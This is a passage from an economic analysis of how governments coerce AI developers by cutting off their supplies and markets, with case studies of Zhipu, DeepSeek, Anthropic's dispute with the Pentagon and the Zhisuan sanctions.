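where σ is the elasticity of substitution between suppliers and is greater than 1.

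This follows from a standard way of describing imperfect substitutes. The basket's price, raised to the power 1 − σ, is a sum with one term for each supplier, and each supplier's share of the sum equals its share of spending. Removing suppliers with combined share w leaves 1 − w of the sum, and solving for the price gives the multiplier. The basket costs more even if none of the remaining suppliers raises its price, because they are imperfect replacements for the ones the buyer lost.

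Clayton and colleagues use a σ of 6 for goods and non-financial services. For finance they use 1.78, a weighted average of published estimates of 1.6 for financial services and 2.2 for insurance.

| Share of supply withheld | Cost multiplier at σ = 6 | Cost multiplier at σ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.46 | 11 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 47 |
| 99% | 2.51 | about 370 |

This formula was built for countries, and applying it to a developer is an extension, but it shows the contrast with market exclusion. Suppose the firm in the earlier example, with revenue of 100 and profit of 15, spends 50 of its 85 in costs on computing, and σ is 6. If the firm keeps using the same amount of computing, a coalition that grows from 50 to 60 percent of supply adds 2.6 to the firm's costs. A coalition that grows from 85 to 95 percent adds 18, which is more than the firm's whole profit. Closing another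 10 percent of the firm's markets costs it 6, whether those markets are the first to close or the last.

The last suppliers to join a coalition can therefore matter more than all the earlier ones, and a small supplier that stays out can undo much of the others' effect. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) argues that a medium-sized economy can withstand much of the coercion if an alternative provider has even 10 percent of the market.

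Their full formula supports a milder version of this claim, because domestic suppliers cushion the loss. In an average country in their data, finance makes up 5 percent of input spending, and foreign providers receive 17 percent of that. If a coalition controls 99 percent of those foreign services, the formula implies that a cutoff lowers profit by about 26 log points. The loss is 11.5 at 90 percent control and 7.7 at 80 percent. Raising the share outside the coalition's control from 1 to 10 percent therefore removes more than half of its financial power, and raising it to 20 percent removes a third of what is left. Even then, the country would give up a good deal by refusing.

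The steepest part of the curve is the least certain. The curve assumes that σ stays the same however much supply disappears, so the cost of the basket becomes infinite when the coalition controls all supply. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that a varying elasticity would be more realistic in such extreme cases. The curve also assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand. A remaining supplier with 10 percent of the market is of little use to a buyer if it has already sold everything it can make.

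### How much power the United States and China have

The estimates use trade and production data from 2019, which avoids the disruption of the pandemic. The economists calculate the power of the United States and China, first alone and then with a coalition. The American coalition includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland and several other countries. The Chinese coalition includes only Russia, Belarus, Syria and Iran besides China. The table shows the estimated loss of profit, in log points, if each hegemon or coalition withheld all its supplies.

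| Country losing supplies | United States alone | American coalition | China alone | Chinese coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 6.5 | 37.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Singapore | 6.2 | 34.0 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| Mexico | 13.8 | 25.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Vietnam | 1.4 | 12.0 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| India | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| China | 0.6 | 4.2 | | |
| United States | | | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Allies add much more to American power than to Chinese power. If only the United States cut off supplies, China could replace most of what it buys from there, but a cutoff by the whole American coalition would cause nearly seven times the loss. Even that loss would be small compared with Singapore's, because China makes so much of what it uses.

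Finance accounts for much of the American coalition's strength. In the average country, the United States supplies 22 percent of foreign financial services and the whole coalition supplies 78 percent. Under the formula, a financial cutoff by the United States alone causes a loss of about 1 log point, while a cutoff by the whole coalition causes a loss of about 7, so a share 3.5 times as large produces more than six times the power. Finance makes up only a twentieth of the average country's input spending but around 40 percent of the coalition's total power over that country. Almost all of China's power comes from goods.

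These figures describe lost profits, and the loss to national income would be much smaller. For the United Arab Emirates, a loss of 37 log points is about 31 percent of profits. In one version of the model, profits are a fifth of national income, so the country would lose around 6 percent of its income.

The financial results depend heavily on how hard foreign financial services are to replace. If σ for finance were 3 or more, American financial power would shrink quickly. The services trade data are also patchy, and using only what countries reported, without filling the gaps, makes the United States look considerably stronger. The broad pattern is similar in data for 2015 and 2022.

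Russia is a rough example of how a buyer can reduce its exposure. After Western sanctions in 2014, it built its own system for messages between banks. In one version of the data, the American coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from about 93 percent to about 84 percent. Clayton and colleagues calculate that this, together with a fall in Russia's overall use of foreign finance, roughly halved the coalition's financial power over the country. They think this loss of power may partly explain why the 2022 sanctions had a muted effect. But other versions of the data show a much smaller change, and the economists call the evidence inconclusive.

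### From a country to a single firm

Some of the model's assumptions fit a firm better than a country. The estimates hold world prices constant, which is doubtful when a large economy loses most of its imports and bids for what remains. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, treats a target as one small firm among many in its industry, so excluding it leaves prices unchanged. That would be reasonable for a start-up that rents a few thousand chips, but not for Anthropic, whose $895 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments are so large that its search for new suppliers could raise prices.

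The formula measures losses after buyers have reorganised and leaves out the disruption before then, so it fits a developer less well than a national economy. An economy can usually survive a bad year while its companies find new suppliers, but a developer that needs a year to move its software to different chips may miss a whole generation of models.

Like a market ban, a supply cutoff hurts a company more when it is the only target than when its whole industry is cut off, because its rivals keep their old costs and can take its customers. But one company can often get around a cutoff more easily than a country can. It might rent chips it isn't allowed to buy or get them through an intermediary, and small quantities are easier to hide.

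Clayton and colleagues also explain why a hegemon gains by combining threats. A buyer that defies it in one relationship can lose all the others, so the hegemon can back each demand with all its threats. For an AI developer, a combined cutoff would block some ways of replacing a lost supplier. A firm that loses its cloud host can rent elsewhere if it still has credit, and a firm that loses its bank may get by if its machines keep running. Losing both could do more harm than the sum of the separate losses, but the simplified formula used for the estimates just adds finance to everything else, so it misses any such extra harm.

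A government that wants to change what a foreign firm does must also decide whom to threaten. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives the example of ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines that print circuits on chips. If the United States wants to stop ASML's sales to China, it can press either the company or the Dutch government.

In their model, pressing firms works well when a technology becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. Each firm that gives up the technology considers only its own loss, not the harm to firms still using it, so the hegemon can push firms out one at a time. A government would consider the combined harm and resist harder. But the hegemon may have little power over the firms whose conduct it wants to change. It can then press their government instead, using a threat against one industry to obtain a change in another.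 By extension, a coalition cannot directly deny inputs to a developer that buys nothing from it, but the developer's home state may depend on the coalition for other things.

In their article on a volatile world, Clayton and colleagues describe using language models to search earnings calls and analysts' reports for evidence of how firms respond in practice. Chinese firms responded to US semiconductor controls by spending more on domestic research, while Western firms mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less to China. Executives may give investors a flattering account of their decisions, so this evidence is a better guide to the direction of the response than to its size.

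### Chips, lithography, cloud and payments

The supplies an AI developer needs differ greatly in how many companies provide them. Estimates for 2025 usually put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales at 80 to 90 percent, excluding the chips that Google and Amazon design largely for their own data centres. If the United States withheld 85 percent of supply, a buyer's chip costs would be multiplied by 1.46 under the formula with a σ of 6, or by 11 if chips were as hard to replace as financial services. Neither elasticity comes from data on AI chips, and how easily chips can be replaced probably depends on the task. An existing model can often run on a different chip after some engineering work, but training a new one requires thousands of chips to work together reliably for weeks.

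Counting chip designers also makes the market look more diverse than it is. Nvidia, AMD and Google all rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which took around 70 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 and had an even larger share of the most advanced production. A buyer that switched from Nvidia to AMD would still depend on TSMC's factories, so a coalition that included Taiwan could withhold both companies' chips.

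The next stage back has only one supplier. Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes ASML as the world's only provider of extreme ultraviolet lithography systems, which chipmakers use to print the finest circuits. The share w is then 1, so the formula gives an infinite price. In practice, a chipmaker without these machines uses older ones, which make less powerful chips or more defective ones. AI developers don't buy lithography machines themselves, so cutting off the machines affects them years later, by limiting how many good chips their domestic suppliers can make.

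Cloud computing has more providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received a little over 60 percent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025. Withholding 63 percent multiplies the cost of the basket by 1.22 if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 6, and by 3.6 if it is 1.78. But the world share can mislead because buyers' options vary by location. Chatham House reports that EU member states remain overwhelmingly dependent on the largest US cloud companies. A developer in Beijing can rent from Alibaba or Tencent, so losing Amazon might cost it very little.

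Payment services are a small expense for a developer, but it needs them for almost every sale. International card networks, mainly Visa and Mastercard, handled about 61 percent of payments with euro-area cards in 2022. A developer that lost access to these networks would have trouble collecting consumer subscriptions, although large business customers could still pay by bank transfer. Input denial and market exclusion overlap in this case, because the developer loses the customers it can't charge. The 2019 estimates combine payments with insurance and the rest of finance, and Clayton and colleagues suspect that this hides how concentrated international payments are.

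An alternative supplier may also depend on the coalition for its own supplies, and the estimates for countries leave out most of these indirect links. Moore Threads, a Chinese designer of AI chips, had revenue of 1.736 billion yuan ($257 million) in the first half of 2026, up 147 percent from a year earlier, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Nvidia takes in more than that in a day, but the important figure for a Chinese buyer is the share of its needs that domestic chips can meet.

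The United States has tried to limit that share by acting further up the supply chain, and on 16 November 2026 it issued a rule tightening its controls on advanced chips. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that people in the industry think China's supply of AI chips could be disrupted in the short term. They think how much will depend on enforcement and on whether Chinese manufacturers have enough capacity.

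### Zhipu after the Entity List

Zhipu's listing in January 2025 is a useful test because it restricted the company's supplies but not its markets. The Commerce Department can license exports to a listed company but generally refuses, according to Malay Mail (2025).

The listing was also likely to last, because the interagency committee that controls the list can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one (Federal Register, 2025). A company that expects to be cut off for years has a stronger reason to pay for new suppliers and rewrite its software.

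Zhipu said at the time that the listing would not greatly affect its business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Impact*. The company had reason to reassure customers and investors, but its later record broadly fits the statement.

Zhipu's models kept improving. In its annual results, filed with HKEX, the company says that its releases from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5 consistently ranked first in the world among open models in leading evaluations. The company chose those evaluations itself, but Hsiao (2026), in *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground*, also reported in June that Zhipu was closing the gap with leading US developers in models for cybersecurity. The export-control listing did not stop Zhipu's progress, but we cannot tell how much it slowed it, because we cannot observe the models Zhipu would have trained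 with unrestricted access to American chips.

The accounts show more strain. Knowledge Atlas' *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), which Zhipu published under its legal name, reports revenue of 954 million yuan, five times that of the same period in 2025. The cost of supplying customers rose more than sevenfold, so gross profit fell from 50 percent of revenue to 26 percent. Research and development spending rose by a third to 2.13 billion yuan, still more than twice revenue.

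More expensive or less efficient computing would produce this pattern, but so would other changes. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) reports that Zhipu was introducing cheaper products and faced growing competition from Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot. Selling more through its own cloud service, where it pays for the computing, would also reduce the margin.

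Zhipu did run short of computing power. Demand had exceeded supply since February 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026), and one new subscription plan passed 400,000 customers in 20 days. Zhipu raised its API prices by 83 percent in the first quarter while requests rose by about 400 percent, according to Particle's *Zhipu Reports 132% Revenue Growth and Wider Losses in First Post-IPO Results*. Input denial should cause a shortage, but Anthropic, which was under no such listing, was also short of computing power in 2026 and paid heavily for short-term capacity. Much of Zhipu's shortage may have come from growing too fast for any supplier to keep up.

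The company responded by moving more of its work to Chinese chips. It rewrote low-level software so that its models would run well on them, and it prepared new models to work on them from the day of release. According to CnTechPost, the company claims that these chips now run its models about as efficiently as the best foreign ones. This engineering raises σ in the formula by making Chinese chips a closer substitute for American ones, which reduces the harm from losing Nvidia. The claim covers running models, which is easier to move between chips than training.

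The effect of the listing is hard to separate from that of the wider US controls. eWeek notes that restrictions on advanced chips affected many Chinese developers and forced them to work around less powerful hardware. Zhipu would have faced those restrictions even if it had not been listed. The listing cut it off from more American items, but the most valuable chips were already off limits to Chinese buyers.

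Enforcement was also incomplete. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, cites a report that large Chinese technology firms were increasingly buying Nvidia's export-controlled B300 chips directly. The report does not mention Zhipu, but if rivals could get these chips and rent out or resell them, the United States withheld a smaller share of supply than its rules suggest.

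The clearest result is in fundraising. Caixin Global reported that Zhipu planned to raise around HK$5 billion in its Hong Kong listing by selling up to 43 million shares, which implies a price of about HK$116 each. According to Conventus Law, Zhipu raised about HK$4.35 billion in January 2026, and more than two-thirds of that came from 11 investors who had committed in advance.

Six months later, Zhipu sold more shares at HK$1,588 each and raised HK$31.41 billion (about US$4 billion). The Standard's *Zhipu AI and other major tech firms raise 68 billion* reports that investors, including sovereign wealth funds, asked for more shares than were on offer.

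The Entity List does not bind investors, so Zhipu could raise money abroad to help pay for more computing, and it named computing infrastructure as one use of the July proceeds. A US asset freeze would have put the foreign money and the American services at risk. Zhipu's record shows how a developer with domestic suppliers and access to capital markets coped with losing American technology, but it would be poor evidence about a firm that lost its chips, cloud host and bank at once.

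## How exclusion spreads to suppliers, investors and customers

Zhipu's investors could stay after it was added to the Entity List, but other measures drive away a targeted firm's business partners. A partner may leave because a law applies to it directly, because it fears punishment for dealings that are still legal, or because earlier departures have made the firm a worse supplier, customer or investment.

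### Laws that bind third parties

A government can usually give orders only to people and companies under its own jurisdiction, but it can use secondary sanctions to put pressure on others. The United States cannot order a bank in Dubai to drop a customer, but it can threaten to cut off the bank's access to dollars if it keeps that customer. In December 2023 it made this threat to foreign banks over dealings with Russia's arms industry, and banks in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and China became much more reluctant to handle Russian payments, including payments for ordinary goods. The threat has little effect on a small bank that does no business in dollars.

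The US ownership rule extends an asset freeze to any company at least half owned by blocked parties, meaning those already under the freeze. It also applies through chains of companies, so if a blocked developer owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the freeze covers B as well. Blocked parties' holdings are added together, so two blocked shareholders with 25 percent each are enough. A single holding of 49 percent is not enough, even if it gives the shareholder control in practice, although the Treasury can still block the company separately. The rule does not extend to a blocked party's own shareholders, so an investor with 60 percent of a blocked developer does not become blocked.

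Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States controls certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or factory equipment. A chip designed in China and manufactured in Taiwan may therefore need an American licence even if no American company takes part in the sale. In 2020 the Commerce Department used a version of this rule against Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. The rule does not apply to manufacturers that use no American technology, but few advanced chipmakers fit that description.

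Governments also spread a ban through the contracts they sign. A contractor agrees not to use the targeted firm's product in its government work and puts the same term into its agreements with subcontractors. The main American law for this is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). FASCSA orders can exclude subcontractors as well as contractors, according to the National Law Review. The defence secretary issues these orders for defence contracts, the homeland security secretary for civilian ones and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies (Mayer Brown, 2026). The obligation covers only government work, so a contractor can usually keep using the product for its other customers.

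Under all these rules, officials decide how far the exclusion extends. The third party has to work out whether it is covered, and it fears a fine, prosecution, or the loss of a licence, a contract or a market.

### The choice between staying and leaving

Even a company that is covered may consider taking the risk, and one that is not covered may worry that the government will punish it anyway. Let G be what a third party gains each year from dealing with the targeted firm, p the chance that a government punishes it that year, and L what the punishment would cost. A third party that wants the highest expected profit leaves when

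G < p × L, which is the same as p > G / L.

Norvane, the hypothetical developer that country B banned, rented a third of its computing power from a cloud company with large government contracts in B. If the lease brings the cloud company $60 million a year after variable costs and the contracts bring it $900 million, the company breaks even on keeping the lease when the chance of losing the contracts is 60/900, or 6.7 percent. If its lawyers put the chance at 10 percent, keeping the lease has an expected cost of $90 million, and the company gives it up. The table compares the cloud company with other companies that Norvane might depend on.

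| Third party | Yearly gain from Norvane ($ million) | Loss if B punishes it ($ million) | Chance of punishment above which it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company with large contracts in B | 60 | 900 | 6.7% |
| The same company, if other customers would replace nine-tenths of the gain | 6 | 900 | 0.7% |
| Cloud company with little business in B | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Cloud company with no business in B | 60 | 0 | It stays |
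| Insurer that uses Norvane's model but could switch to a similar one | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |

Norvane can replace its host most easily with a company that has little to lose in B, if one exists and has machines to spare. In a computing shortage, the replacement may have no spare capacity, and the original host risks little by dropping Norvane because someone else will rent the machines.

Customers can be quicker to leave than suppliers. A customer gains from staying only to the extent that the firm's model is better or cheaper than the next best one, after accounting for the cost of switching. When several developers sell similar models, this gain may be much smaller than what the customer pays, so even a remote threat can outweigh it.

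The type of penalty also matters. US law usually caps the civil fine for breaching sanctions at twice the value of the transaction, or at a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars if that is higher. A supplier with a 40 percent contribution margin would break even on a large sale if the chance of such a fine were 20 percent. The threat of losing a whole market or the ability to make dollar payments can deter a supplier even when the chance is far smaller. Executives who break the law wilfully also risk prison, which they are unlikely to weigh against a sales margin.

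A partner with a large enough stake may stay despite considerable risk. Google is Anthropic's host, reseller and investor, so its G includes its earnings from all three roles. A partner this large can also lower p by lobbying or suing the government.

### Withdrawal that the law does not require

Over-compliance is a decision made by a company's lawyers, its compliance department or the manager who signs contracts. They may fear that they have misread a vague rule, that the government will tighten it, or that officials will resent the company for staying. Suppose B's ban does not cover cloud leases and the real chance of punishment is 2 percent. The cloud company should stay, since it breaks even at a 6.7 percent chance, but it will leave if the ban's wording leads its lawyers to think the chance is 10 percent. A licence or written assurance from B could bring it back.

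Checking compliance also costs money. If a bank spends $1 million a year reviewing payments for a risky customer that brings in $500,000, it will drop the customer even when it sees no chance of a penalty. Small firms are more likely than large ones to be dropped for this reason because they bring in less business to cover the cost.

The French bank BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to pay nearly $9 billion for handling dollar payments that broke US sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. A bank that earns a few million dollars a year from a group of customers could reasonably drop them all to avoid a small chance of a penalty like that.

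Borchert, De Haas, Kirschenmann and Schultz measured the damage from this kind of caution in *Broken Relationships* (2023). Local banks rely on large international banks, called correspondents, to send payments abroad. As enforcement of financial-crime rules became stricter, correspondents ended many of these relationships. The economists obtained confidential data on which local banks in emerging Europe had lost a correspondent, and matched it with the exports of those banks' business customers. Firms exported less after their bank lost a correspondent, and some stopped exporting to certain markets. Higher domestic sales made up only part of the loss, so the firms' total revenue and employment fell.

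These exporters lost sales, even if they had done nothing wrong, because a correspondent bank had decided that its whole relationship with their bank was not worth the risk. The study covers rules against financial crime in general, so applying it to a sanction on one AI developer extrapolates from its findings. It suggests that customers could lose the means to pay the developer even if no government had told them to stop buying, especially if their banks depend on only a few correspondents.

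Suppliers also withdraw further than they have to. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, combines the lists of Chinese companies under US export controls with a database of supply relationships between firms. It compares what happened to American companies whose Chinese customers had come under controls with what happened to other American firms.

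The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers not under controls. They may have feared that the uncontrolled customers would be next, or decided that China was no longer worth the trouble. The economists found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost business by moving supply relationships to the United States or friendly countries.

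Investors expected the controls to be expensive for the affected suppliers, whose shares did about 2.5 percent worse than predicted around the announcement. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, for a total of $130 billion. Bank lending to the suppliers, their profits and their employment also fell.

The fall in share prices reflects investors' forecasts, which may have been based partly on worsening relations between the two countries as well as the loss of particular customers. Most of the customers also bought physical goods and technology, while an AI developer mainly rents computing. But the study provides unusually direct evidence that suppliers stop dealing with companies nobody has named. It also shows that G can be large in practice, because the suppliers gave up business that mattered to their lenders and employees.

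### When losses cause more losses

Partners may also leave an AI developer even if they fear no government. Software companies build a model into their products because many customers want it, so they have less reason to do this work when the model's developer loses a large market. Each missing integration then makes the model less useful to buyers in countries that never banned it. Customers, programmers and investors may leave because they fear depending on a firm that is falling behind.

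These further losses could change the outcome of a ban. Suppose a closure removes 10 percent of a firm's revenue, and each dollar of lost revenue leads to another 30 cents of losses through missing integrations and cautious buyers. Those losses cause more in the same proportion, for a total of 10 / (1 − 0.3), or 14.3 percent. The firm in the earlier worked example complies once it expects to lose more than 13.3 percent, so it would comply if it counted these further losses but refuse if it considered only the closed market. At 60 cents for each dollar, the total would be 25 percent. Nobody has measured this ratio for an AI developer, and it probably differs considerably between a consumer chatbot and a model that businesses have built into their own systems.

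More expensive capital has a similar effect. To raise $10 billion, a company worth $90 billion beforehand has to sell new investors a tenth of itself. If the threat of sanctions lowers its value to $40 billion, it has to sell a fifth to raise the same amount. It may then raise less and train a smaller model, which gives customers another reason to leave.

The process fades out if each round of losses is smaller than the last. Cash helps, because a firm with enough of it can keep training models while its revenue recovers. Long contracts also help, since a cloud company that has built data centres for one developer would rather see it survive than look for a new tenant. A product that is clearly better than its rivals can keep customers throughout.

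### DeepSeek and products built on its models

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its models, so other companies can build products on them without buying anything from it. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that a US Department of Homeland Security order dated 24 July 2026 requires civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove those they already have. The order also applies to other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies can ask for exceptions.

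The department issued the order under FASCSA, on the recommendation of the Federal Acquisition Security Council. The order does not apply to national-security systems or to systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence. Separate officials are responsible for defence and intelligence contracts, so excluding a firm from the whole federal government can take several orders.

The ban on new purchases took effect as soon as the department issued the order. According to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*, the notice became public only on 19 October, a day before its publication in the Federal Register as document 2026-21447. A software company that relied on the Federal Register could therefore have offered an agency a DeepSeek-based product in September without knowing that the agency was no longer allowed to buy it. Companies unaware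 of the order had no reason to over-comply, so any over-compliance probably began in October.

DeepSeek itself probably lost little revenue. Several federal agencies had already barred its chatbot from their devices in 2025, and vendors that run its published weights owe it nothing. These vendors bear most of the cost. A company that earns $20 million a year from civilian agencies would readily spend $500,000 to replace the DeepSeek model in its product. It would probably make the same change for its private customers, because maintaining two versions costs more. A hospital chain with no federal contracts could then lose DeepSeek from its software because its vendor wanted to keep the Department of Agriculture as a customer.

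The wording may also make vendors more cautious than the department intended. It plainly covers a product that runs a DeepSeek model, but it is less clear whether it covers an American model trained partly on DeepSeek's answers, or a program with some code written by DeepSeek. A vendor that cannot trace every component may decide to avoid anything connected with the company.

The order does not apply to companies that do not sell to civilian agencies, so it does not prevent them from downloading the next DeepSeek model. By early December 2026, the order had been public for less than seven weeks, which was too short a time to tell how many vendors had changed the products they sold to private customers.

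### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The broadest test of over-compliance so far involves Anthropic and its own government. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. As the department's deadline expired on 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used social media to announce bans on the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws on 3 March.

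In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin found a wide gap between the announcements and the government's legal powers.

| Measure | Scope that officials announced | Scope in law |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some to phase it out | Federal agencies only |
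| Hegseth's post | No company that does business with the military may have any commercial dealings with Anthropic | None, as the government's lawyer conceded in court |
| Designation under Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Anthropic is a supply-chain risk | Work on the Defense Department's national-security systems, as a contractor or subcontractor |
| Designation under Section 4713, part of FASCSA | Anthropic is a supply-chain risk | Use of Claude in the Defense Department's information systems, by the department or its contractors |

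Hegseth's post described a secondary sanction because it threatened third parties with losing their military business if they dealt with Anthropic. The government's lawyer told Judge Lin that the statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and that the department did not intend to drop contractors for unrelated dealings with the company. He also agreed that, under the Section 3252 designation, a contractor could use Anthropic's coding tool to write software for a national-security system. When the judge asked why Hegseth had made a public statement with no legal effect, the lawyer said he did not know.

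Anthropic had tried to reassure customers weeks earlier. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Customers could not treat his reading as neutral because he is Anthropic's chief executive. Meanwhile, defence contractors had to certify that they were not using Anthropic's models in their Pentagon work, and law firms were telling clients with government contracts to check their use of Claude and prepare alternatives (Fortune, 2026).

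Customers reacted quickly. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports the losses that Anthropic's executives described in sworn statements. They expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and planned Defense Department contracts. Anthropic was also losing business that the designations did not cover. Negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions broke down, another customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company cut a $10 million contract in half, citing the dispute with the Pentagon. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic about the risk of being associated with it.

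After the president's post, the agency that runs shared services for the federal government removed Claude from its AI platform, and the Treasury said it would end all use of Claude. A partner using Claude in a project for the Food and Drug Administration switched to a rival model, and Anthropic lost more than $100 million in expected sales as a result. The Food and Drug Administration has nothing to do with weapons, but its suppliers had reason to think the president's instruction applied to them.

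The financial institutions are the clearest example of over-compliance. They gained little from Claude if a rival model could do most of the same work, and nobody could say how far the government might go against companies that kept using it. Hegseth's post raised buyers' estimates of both p and L. The concession in court should have lowered them, but the government refused to accept a binding order against the threat and said it would take further action "as needed".

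Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated that the company could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone, and several billion in total if customers interpreted the measures broadly. By these estimates, most of the possible loss would come from companies that could legally stay. Rao was helping to persuade a judge that the harm was serious, so he had a reason to give high estimates, and some of the lost deals might have failed anyway. But Judge Lin accepted the evidence of harm as concrete, and some customers said they left because of the government's actions, which is good evidence that those actions caused some of the losses.

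Rao also warned that the measures would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. Amazon's April commitment and the company's large cash reserves show that it still had access to capital, and revenue grew so fast in 2026 that any lost sales were probably small next to the new ones. We can't tell from this what would have happened if the broadest threats had gone unchallenged. The company sued within ten days of Hegseth's post, and Judge Lin ruled for it on 26 March, so customers waited only a month to learn that a court considered the measures probably illegal.

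Her injunction covered 17 agencies, but it was unclear whether it affected the second designation, because Congress gave only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, the power to review decisions under Section 4713. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Breaking Defense that some lawyers thought the injunction did not affect that designation, in which case Anthropic's practical position had barely changed.

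The two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government planned to appeal. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the difference between Sections 3252 and 4713. Section 3252 concerns sabotage and subversion by an "adversary". The majority read Section 4713 to cover any person who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. They thought Anthropic met that test because it shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and would not permit two uses. They also accepted that the Pentagon could make a clean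 break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a supplier that openly enforces its contract terms.

The broader reading could affect companies that never dealt with Anthropic. Henderson pointed out that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint for the technology industry, whose companies would all prefer a narrower law. A rival developer that watched Anthropic lose contracts may drop its own restrictions before anyone threatens it, in which case the government would have changed that firm's conduct without excluding it.

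Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary almost unlimited power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear it, since it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until a court rules otherwise, the Section 4713 exclusion remains in effect, but the Section 3252 designation does not. Neither has ever restricted the use of Claude by companies with no defence contracts.

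### Zhisuan and the incubator that funded it

On 19 October 2026 the United States sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a startup founded by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Ding had told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's technology. Prosecutors accused him of copying more than 2,000 pages of Google's confidential information, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to AP's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026), a judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison.

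The same measure named MiraclePlus, an incubator that had given Zhisuan seed capital in return for a stake, and three entities linked to it. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) identifies two of them as venture capital funds that MiraclePlus manages and the third as a company that the first fund wholly owns. The ownership rule applies only to companies that a blocked party owns, so it could not have extended a freeze from Zhisuan to its investor, and the government had to name MiraclePlus directly. It could do so because the law it used, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, also covers those who give significant support to the theft of trade secrets.

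The penalties would be severe for any investor that needs American money. *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, freezes the funds' property under US jurisdiction and bans all transactions with them except imports of goods. It also bars Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that a licence allows some existing dealings to wind down until 19 January 2027.

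The United States named all five entities at once, so the measure was not yet a cascade. A cascade could start among the other startups in MiraclePlus's funds. Incubators usually take small stakes, and the ownership rule does not cover a startup in which blocked parties own less than half. But an American investor that wants to join such a startup's next funding round may need a blocked fund's signature. The investor could ask the startup to remove the fund first, or invest in another company. A startup that never had a connection with Ding might then have more trouble raising money because it shares an investor with Zhisuan.

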